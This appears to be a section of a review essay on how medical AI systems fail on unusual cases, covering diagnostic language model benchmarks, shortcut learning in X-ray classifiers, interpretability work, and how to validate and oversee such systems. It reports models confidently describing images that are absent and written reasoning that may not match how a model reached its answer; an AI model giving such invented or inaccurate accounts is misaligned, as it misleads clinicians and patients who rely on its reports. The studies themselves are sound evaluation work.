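Kim's team also tested whether the models were more confident than they should have been. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days so that the wording varied slightly, and treated agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. They then calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 15 times gets the worst possible score, 1. If it gives that answer only nine times out of 15, its confidence is 0.6 and its score is 0.36.

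Even the four best models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were even more overconfident. Their accuracy and Brier scores were much worse than on a set of 254 ordinary clinical questions.

However, Kim and colleagues set the models, where possible, to give their most likely answer every time. A model on this setting could give the same answer to 15 almost identical questions even if it assigned that answer a probability of only 40%. So the test may partly measure repetition rather than confidence. Even so, a doctor who asked a model the same question twice and got the same answer might be wrongly reassured.

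The physicians had blind spots too. At least three of the five got the same 20 questions wrong, which could mean that those questions were faulty. To test this, the researchers looked at DeepSeek-R1's answers to them. It was consistently right on nine, consistently wrong on eight, and inconsistent on three. The researchers argue that faulty questions would have made both the physicians and the model answer inconsistently.

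That argument works for vague questions, but not for questions whose official answer is wrong, because the physicians and the model might all confidently choose the better answer and be marked wrong. Kim's team inspected the eight questions that both had missed and found no systematic flaws. It would also help to know whether the physicians and the model had chosen the same wrong answers.

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on these 20 questions, almost the same as its overall score of 52%. The physicians averaged 36% on them and 73% on the rest, partly because of how the researchers picked the questions. The comparison is rough with so few questions, but it suggests that a doctor's sense of which cases are difficult may be a poor guide to where a model will fail. On the nine questions the model answered correctly, it seems to have followed the stated conditions, while most of the physicians did not.

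### Changing the decisive symptom

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, came closer to isolating the effect by using pairs of cases. They took synthetic patient records and used a language model to change only the findings that separated the right diagnosis from its closest rival. For example, a case that suggests pneumonia might stay mostly the same, except for a few details that now point to a clot in the lungs. A model that relies on the general picture will give the same diagnosis for both cases.

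The benchmark has 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. These are the results for four well-known models:

| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis, after getting the original right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

The researchers conclude that models that are better at diagnosis can be more prone to fixation, because they have learned the usual patterns too well. The figures only partly support this. When GPT-5 got the original case right, it also got the altered case right 29% of the time (15.8 divided by 54.3), and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude kept the old diagnosis less often, but only because it more often switched to another wrong diagnosis.

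The models' low scores on the original cases may reflect how hard those cases were. The team deliberately chose records in which the right diagnosis and the closest alternative were almost equally probable, so even an excellent doctor might have got many of them wrong. The altered cases should have been easier because they included findings that favoured one of the two diagnoses.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had also helped to select the cases. The team kept a pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. So the models often accepted a diagnosis when they saw it but failed to reach it themselves. This is similar to the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not write a poem in it. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms altogether in more than a third of the errors that the team analysed for it.

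Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, which supports the quality of the cases. But they were judging whether the diagnoses were appropriate, which is easier than making a diagnosis without help, so their approval doesn't show how often doctors would make the same mistake as the models.

### What newer models add

Bedi's and Kim's studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests, including mARC-QA. The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025. The models averaged about 37% on mARC-QA and 78% on MedQA. These averages include many small models, so they don't show how well the best ones did. There seem to be no published results yet for the leading models of mid-2026 on mARC-QA or the none-of-the-others test.

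Warner and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answers, which doesn't change the medical content of the questions. On mARC-QA, the scores of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 percentage points when the order changed between runs, but by two points when it stayed the same. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by five points with shuffling, and by three and two points, respectively, without it. In Freeborn's terms, Grok 4 failed a simple test of stability. Adding one more wrong answer to another set of exam questions also lowered many models' scores, especially smaller models' scores.

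The collection also includes an older none-of-the-others test. Warner's team ran it on gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with adjustable reasoning effort. More effort improved the models' results on almost every test, but not on this one. Something other than longer reasoning may therefore explain why the reasoning models in Bedi's study had smaller drops.

Longer reasoning may be a sign that an answer is wrong. In the study by Moëll and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's longer answers were more likely to be wrong, though it made only seven errors. Warner and colleagues saw the same pattern in many models. They think models reason for longer when a question is hard or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, and that the extra reasoning doesn't cause the errors.

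Another test in the collection, the script concordance test, requires a model to respond to new evidence. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis and then adds a new finding, and the model judges how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis. These questions often have no single right answer, so examiners usually give credit for an answer according to how many experts on a panel chose it. The collection has 750 of these questions, but its overall ranking combines them with 18 other tests, so a model's rank doesn't show how well it revises a diagnosis. A separate score for these questions would still measure only how closely the model agrees with experts.

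Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) plan a study that should provide better evidence about newer models. In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they propose comparing models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with expert clinicians and medical students on five urgent-care cases. They will test each developer's models with and without extended reasoning, and raters will score the written reasoning as well as the conclusion. They expect results in winter 2027. The raters can score only what the models write, which may be an inaccurate account of how the models reached their conclusions, as Claude's account of how it adds was.

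### A diagnosis that the model hadn't written down

The main evidence on the other side comes from a study of a language model's internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose one other symptom to ask about in a medical case. The patient was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model chose to ask about visual disturbances.

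This is a good choice because her symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect vision. The prompt didn't name the condition, but before the model answered, internal features that normally respond to the word "preeclampsia", or to discussions of the condition, had become active. Her pregnancy contributed most to this, followed by her blood pressure. These features activated others for further signs of pre-eclampsia, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, the model's second most likely answer. Features for gallbladder and bile duct problems were also active.

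When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease, which was the other diagnosis the model had represented. Li's team used the same kind of intervention on the Othello board. The changed answer is strong evidence that the model used an unstated diagnosis to choose its question, and didn't just match the description of the patient to a stored reply.

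This result is weaker evidence that the model would cope with an unusual patient, because Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case. A student could learn by rote that high blood pressure in pregnancy suggests pre-eclampsia. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

Another of their examples is less clear. A 45-year-old man was tired and breathless, with swollen ankles, and the model asked about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But the man's symptoms had only a weak effect on the features for the second condition. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions or was influenced by how dangerous the second one is. They found that the model often uses several rules of thumb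 at once, some more medically sound than others.

These findings are compatible with the poor exam results, because a model can form a diagnosis internally and still get it wrong when a familiar cue outweighs a decisive detail. Researchers could test this by combining the two methods. Pre-eclampsia normally develops only after the twentieth week, so they could change the woman's pregnancy from 30 weeks to 10 and change nothing else. If the pre-eclampsia features stayed just as active and the model still produced a question about her vision, it would probably be responding to pregnancy and high blood pressure regardless of the stage of pregnancy.

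## Medical image models that answer without seeing the disease

Claude received the pregnant patient's symptoms in writing, but a model that reads X-rays has to find the signs of disease itself. It usually learns by imitating doctors' labels, and training rewards it for matching the label, whatever part of the image it uses. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) gives the example of a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A model could learn to look for the drain and miss untreated patients. Like the brake light in the driving example, the drain results from the expert's decision.

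### A model that recognised the hospital

Zech's team trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. The team tested the network on new X-rays from the same two places and on 3,807 from Indiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

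The network had an AUC of 0.931 on X-rays from the familiar hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The first score was inflated because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, ranking them by hospital alone gives the right order about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both come from the same hospital, so we have to guess and are right half the time. Hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of about 0.86, and the team calculated 0.861.

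A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. To find out how, the researchers divided each image into 49 squares and calculated how strongly each square indicated a particular hospital. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative because technicians put a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens wouldn't have removed the shortcut, though, because so many other squares also identified the hospital.

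A network that can recognise the hospital needn't use it to predict pneumonia. The team tested this by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

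When the hospital predicted the label more strongly, the network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that it was using the hospital as a shortcut.

### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection of images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 all came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

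These networks lost half of their predictive performance when the team tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, where both groups of patients came from the same region. Those networks did well on new Spanish X-rays but poorly on the first collection.

The researchers then made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. The method gradually changes a reference image into the patient's X-ray and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking left and right, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm.

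DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the letters mattered by swapping them between a COVID-positive X-ray and a COVID-negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a millionfold. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, only four of 1,000 swaps had a larger effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders up to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold, probably because patients in the two collections had stood differently. We can't infer the average size of the effect from these individual examples.

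Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, using sex to predict the disease would help at both. The team concludes that only a minority of its networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much came from shortcuts that work at both hospitals.

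### Models that held up elsewhere

Some image models work at new hospitals. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on NIH X-rays alone, its AUC was 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana. A network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana. Neither drop was statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real decline. Each network did significantly worse at the other's hospital.

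The network trained on both hospital systems had the largest drop, but it still scored the highest of the three in Indiana, at 0.815. A large drop may therefore mean that a model's score was too high at the hospitals where it was trained, not that it does worse than other models at a new hospital.

Zech's team also cites a 2017 study in which Ting and colleagues tested networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' AUC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983.

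Better data and training can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists. It found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network to make predictions that didn't depend on whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. The beam's direction can act as a shortcut because patients too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken from the front. The network did better than a conventionally trained one on X-rays from an outside hospital.

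A prospective trial, which follows new patients as doctors treat them, is a more realistic test than running a model on old images. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who read mammograms with AI found more cancers than those who read them in the usual way. This is good evidence that the software helps radiologists find cancer, but it doesn't show which cues the software used.

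### Taking the image away

Newer models read text as well as images, so they can also find shortcuts in the wording of a question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical questions published by the journals JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions.

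Many of these questions describe the patient in enough detail for a good guess. The researchers therefore chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. In another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct.

| Model | With image | No image | No image, options shuffled | Original image (40 questions) | Image replaced (40 questions) |
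|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, scored so low without images because it usually declined to answer, which was the right response.

One question reads only "What is the diagnosis?" The options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis (an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles), endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. With the image, all the models correctly chose dermatomyositis. Without it, GPT-5 and Gemini still chose dermatomyositis, even after the researchers shuffled the options. o3 chose endocarditis, and GPT-4o responded with a request for a description of the image.

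When the researchers showed the models an image of endocarditis instead, GPT-5, Gemini and o3 all changed their answer to endocarditis. With an image of lichen planus, GPT-5 and o3 were right again, but Gemini went back to dermatomyositis. None of the models identified porphyria.

Gu and colleagues take the lower scores on replaced images as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the new images, it would have repeated its original answers. Since 83.3% of those were now wrong, it could have scored at most about 17%. It scored 51.7%, so it must often have used the image. The researchers also acknowledge that the replacement images may have been harder to interpret.

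### Is the test at fault, or the model?

A model that answers correctly without the image may only be using clues in the question. When Gu's team replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20%, the same as guessing, so the original options must have helped it.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Mirage*. They trained a small language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, without any of the images. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model that can't see X-rays can't read them better than a radiologist, so its score shows that the test is faulty.

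Asadi's team also reports that leading models keep 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images are missing. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing, because one of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that gets 70% of such questions right with the image and 50% right by guessing without it keeps 71% of its accuracy.

A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has one. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two models of different sizes that scored 94.6% and 95.1% on a set of pathology questions. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. The larger model's smaller drop may only mean that it is better at guessing from the text.

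However, describing an image that isn't there is a fault of the model. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about missing images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis, its answers often included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model might report skin cancer.

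Both faults can occur in the same question. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) includes a question about "the condition in which the ventricles are enlarged as seen in this image". This wording states the finding, so a medical student could suggest an answer without looking at the image. The model Qwen2.5-VL-32B named a heart disease when given a blank image, although it should have said that there was nothing to see. It named hydrocephalus, which enlarges the ventricles of the brain, when given an unrelated image.

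The same study by Asadi's team also contains evidence that leading models use images. From a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Gemini 3 Pro still answered 52.3% of the remaining 514 correctly when given the images.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, devised a better test than removing the image. They asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then replaced it with another patient's X-ray. If the new patient has the same label, the model's answer should stay the same, and if the label is the opposite, it should change. These are the results for questions that each model had originally answered correctly:

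| Model | Same label: kept its answer | Opposite label: changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answer about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so its answers didn't depend on the finding. The other three models used the image, but when their original answer became wrong, they still gave it about half the time.

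Some of those failures may be due to the labels, which came from radiology reports. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists agreed with the labels 86% and 82% of the time. The models and other systems in the study scored between 50% and 73%.

Not every recent model invents findings. When given no image, Gemma declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma usually replied that it couldn't answer because the image showed no chest.

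Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model uses the image. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 models on Japanese licensing exams with and without the images. For the commercial models, adding the image corrected many more answers than it made wrong. The models built for medicine did no better than guessing on questions whose answer options appeared only in the image.

### Training a model to decline

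Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training objective. If *Q* is the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, the most that a model can gain on average by using the image is

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose doctors answer "yes" to a certain question for 90% of patients, and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image can give "yes" a probability of 0.9, which earns an average of −0.33 per answer on the objective for imitation training. Reading the image perfectly would earn zero. If the answers were evenly split, ignoring the image would earn −0.69, so the lopsided question offers less than half as much reward for learning to read the image.

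Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so they include no examples of an expert declining to answer. Ahmed's team paired each question separately with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten different models, the rate of invented answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. In four runs of one model, however, the training also made it wrongly decline 3.5% to 25% of questions that had the proper image.

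Whether a model should decline to answer is harder to judge when an image is poor than when it is missing, because a blurred image may still show enough for a diagnosis. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images that the medical model MedGemma had interpreted correctly and gradually blurred them or added noise until they were completely black. The model had the option of declining. They identified the first level of damage at which its confident, correct answers were no more common than if it had always given the most frequent answer. At that level, MedGemma still answered between 16% and 100% of the questions, depending on the type of image and how it was degraded. Some of these answers were right, so a model that declined every time would also make mistakes.

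## When to trust a learned policy with an unfamiliar patient

A hospital considering a surgical robot or a diagnostic model has to decide whether to use it before anyone has settled if such systems understand anything. Some philosophers think the hospital needn't wait for an answer, because doctors have never required that kind of understanding from their tools. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood.

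### Trusting what works

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London turned such examples into a general argument, which *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* by Ratti and Zuchowski reconstructs. Doctors often know that a treatment helps without knowing the steps by which it works or having a theory that explains them. They can still learn that a drug works from randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to a treatment or an alternative. Learned models also link inputs with outputs by hidden steps and without a theory, so London concludes that hospitals can handle them in the same way, by testing each model on a specific task and using it only for that task. He adds that if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, it will miss diagnoses that the more accurate one would have caught.

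The restriction to a specific task is important. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. In London's view, the network was right about deaths under standard care, but it was dangerous to use it for something else, such as choosing whom to send home.

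Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position called computational reliabilism. On their account, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff have good reason to believe its next result. Four kinds of evidence can support this without anyone having to follow the program's internal steps: comparison with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result doesn't depend on a quirk of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

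Durán and Jongsma doubt that explaining those steps would solve the problem. If a second program draws a heat map of the parts of a scan that the first one relied on, a doctor has to decide whether to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. Their doubt seems too pessimistic, because a doctor could come to trust an explanation of a medical model if it passed the kind of intervention test that Li's team used on the Othello network. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as a further sign of reliability, but not as enough by itself.

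They also argue that a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, two doctors who trust it completely may still act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other, wanting to spare the baby the side effects, waits for symptoms. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that decisions doctors share with patients therefore need more than a validated model. If a model recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, she will want to know why it ranks this above the alternatives, and a doctor who can only cite its accuracy can't help her weigh them. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it applies equally to ordinary and unusual patients.

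*On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI* (2026), a response to Durán and Jongsma, criticizes them for overlooking the methods that economists and epidemiologists already use to study causes, and calls for rigorous validation instead. But validation also has to establish which patients its results apply to, because every test includes some patients and leaves out others.

### From the patients in the trial to the next one

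The anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but it killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it routinely. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, cite this case and add that trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of potential participants. Averages can also mislead about patients inside a trial. In a European trial, surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck seemed to raise mortality slightly on average, but it benefited patients whose arteries had narrowed severely.

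*Randomised trials in context* sets out the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's point that a successful trial is good evidence that a treatment helped some of the people in it. We need further evidence to conclude that the treatment will help people elsewhere.

Knowing how a treatment works is usually thought to help doctors judge whether it will work in patients unlike those in the trial. If a trial took nobody over 60, a doctor would probably still give the drug to a patient of 61, whose body works much like those of the people in the trial, but might hesitate with a patient of 90. Similarly, if engineers knew that a surgical robot's policy identified the cystic duct by tracing it from the gallbladder to the main bile duct, they would expect it to find the duct in a patient whose duct lay on the right, but if they knew that it picked the tube on the left, they would expect it to cut the artery.

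But reasoning about mechanisms can go badly wrong. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to save lives after a heart attack. In the trial that tested this, 4.5% of patients taking either of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had some other effect that nobody suspected. Researchers who find one sound mechanism in a network run a similar risk, because another mechanism may outweigh it, as in the work on syllogisms.

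The philosopher Daniel Steel points out a circularity here too. To be sure that a new patient resembles the old ones in every relevant way, a doctor would already have to know how the treatment acts in the new patient, and then the trial would be unnecessary. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the treatment's action at which the new and old patients are most likely to differ. Howick and colleagues don't think this is a robust solution for drugs, partly because our knowledge of the body is so incomplete.

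This approach may work better for networks, because researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the test as often as they like. They could move the duct in a simulated image, then check whether the network's internal record of the duct's position changed and whether the robot's arm followed. They could do this without a full account of how the network works.

Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that developers record the conditions under which a model is useful, much as clinical research does for drugs. Drugs work only under certain conditions. *When randomization is not enough* points out, for example, that an antibiotic cures an infection only if the bacteria are susceptible to it. Clinical research gradually finds the range of doses, patients and circumstances in which a drug is useful. For a model, the record would include who should use it, on what equipment, and which patients supplied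 its data. A doctor could then compare her own patient with the record.

The surgeon would still have to decide which differences matter. Rothwell thinks this takes clinical rather than statistical expertise (*Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, 2006). A surgeon knows, for instance, that the course of an artery matters more to this operation than the patient's height. If the patient falls outside the boundaries, the surgeon can't use the record to predict what the model will do.

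If a learned policy has a good record with similar patients, we can trust it even if it doesn't understand the concepts it acts on. For other patients, we need more evidence than that record. Knowing what the policy responds to can help, but testing it on such patients is more direct.

### A surgeon facing the same artery

Doctors also go beyond the evidence when a patient is unusual. They adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses partly from experience, and they can't always say what they are relying on. Their pattern recognition can fail much as a network's does. In 2003 Lawrence Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries from keyhole gallbladder operations and attributed 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion, typically one in which the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct.

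A robot should therefore be compared with a surgeon operating on the same unusual patient, and surgeons make mistakes. Physicians, too, missed about a third of the exam questions written to provoke inflexible thinking.

Surgeons have options that a robot may lack. They are taught to clip nothing until they have cleared enough tissue to see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder. A surgeon who can't get that view can dissect further, inject dye and take an X-ray, call a colleague, or switch to a different operation. A test that gave the surgeon and the robot 40 seconds each to make a cut would leave out much of what makes surgeons safe.

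### What a run of successes can show

SRT-H succeeded on all eight of its test gallbladders. Suppose that a robot fails at a rate *p* and that its operations are independent, so that the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound. For eight successes it is about 31%, so a robot that fails on almost a third of gallbladders could have achieved the same record with some luck.

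| Successes in a row | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the robot fails once, showing that its failure rate is below 1% would take 473 operations instead of 299.

These figures apply only to patients like those in the test. If 2% of patients have unusual anatomy, a random group of eight has a 15% chance of including at least one of them. A trial that enrolled patients at random would need about 15,000 to include 299 with unusual anatomy.

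An average can easily hide them. Take a robot that succeeds on 99% of ordinary patients and 50% of the unusual 2%. Its overall success rate is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.9802,

or about 98%. In 1,000 operations, it fails on about ten of the 980 ordinary patients and ten of the 20 unusual ones. Another robot that succeeds on 97% of both groups has a lower average, but anyone with an artery in a strange place should much prefer it. A hospital that sees only the averages would choose the first robot.

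### Testing rare anatomy on purpose

Testers can create unusual cases instead of waiting for unusual patients. They can build phantoms with branched arteries, or switch the tubes in animal tissue, as in the SurgVIL trials. For a diagnostic model, they can alter familiar cases, as in the none-of-the-others test.

Testing a model on unfamiliar patients is a good way to expose its failures. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites image models, trained on patients of mixed ages, that failed on X-rays of children's wrists. Children's bones have growth plates, and the models' ability to recognise a healthy wrist fell sharply. The paper also cites a review of radiology models, most of which did at least somewhat worse on patients from outside the original data.

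Such tests are less useful for proving that a system is safe. A phantom with a branched artery may differ from a patient in other ways, and testers can include only the variations they think of. They also need a run of successes for each kind of variation. Toma and Yusupov estimate that covering every diagnosis in detail, with its subtypes, stages, patient groups and equipment, would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers. Their estimate is rough, but these factors multiply in testing too, so testers cannot cover every combination. It is often sensible to train a model on the cases it failed, but developers then need new cases to find out whether it has learned anything more general.

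With language models, testers can also grade the reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve models against the steps that ten medical experts wrote out for answering 500 difficult questions. Some correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model, scored highest for reasoning, ahead of larger models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so measuring accuracy alone would have given a different result.

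Experts took about 62 hours to grade the answers, while a language model acting as judge took under an hour. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 with the experts' when it could compare answers with the experts' written steps, but no more than 0.27 when it couldn't. Automatic grading therefore seems to need an expert who has already worked through the case, and an unusual patient may not have one. A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer, as Claude's explanation of its addition did.

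### Noticing an unfamiliar patient

Because tests can't cover everything, Toma and Yusupov recommend a second program that alerts doctors when a patient differs too much from the training data. One common method records the network's internal activity for each training case as a list of numbers, *z*, and calculates the average μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers usually vary together. For a new patient, it calculates

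*D*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ),

which measures how far the patient is from the average, relative to the usual variation. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the program raises an alert.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unusual patients are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are unusual, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary patients. It will flag 18 unusual patients and 49 ordinary ones. Nearly three quarters of the alerts will be false, and staff may begin to ignore them.

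Detectors can also mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to the animals and vehicles. Detectors also have trouble with subtle differences, as Ahmed's team found with X-rays of the wrong patient.

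A detector that relies on the network's own activity may also miss switched tubes if the surgical policy ignores which one is the artery, because that activity could look normal. The same detector might raise an alert over the red dye that SRT-H coped with. For this operation, checking the anatomy directly would be better, for example by confirming that exactly two tubes enter the gallbladder. The checking program would also need testing on rare anatomy.

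### Handing the case to a clinician

An alert is useful only if someone can handle the case better than the policy. If the policy alone would be expected to fail with ten of 20 unusual patients, and clinicians take over the 18 that the detector flags and succeed with 90% of them, the expected number of failures falls to about three, including one from the two patients the detector misses.

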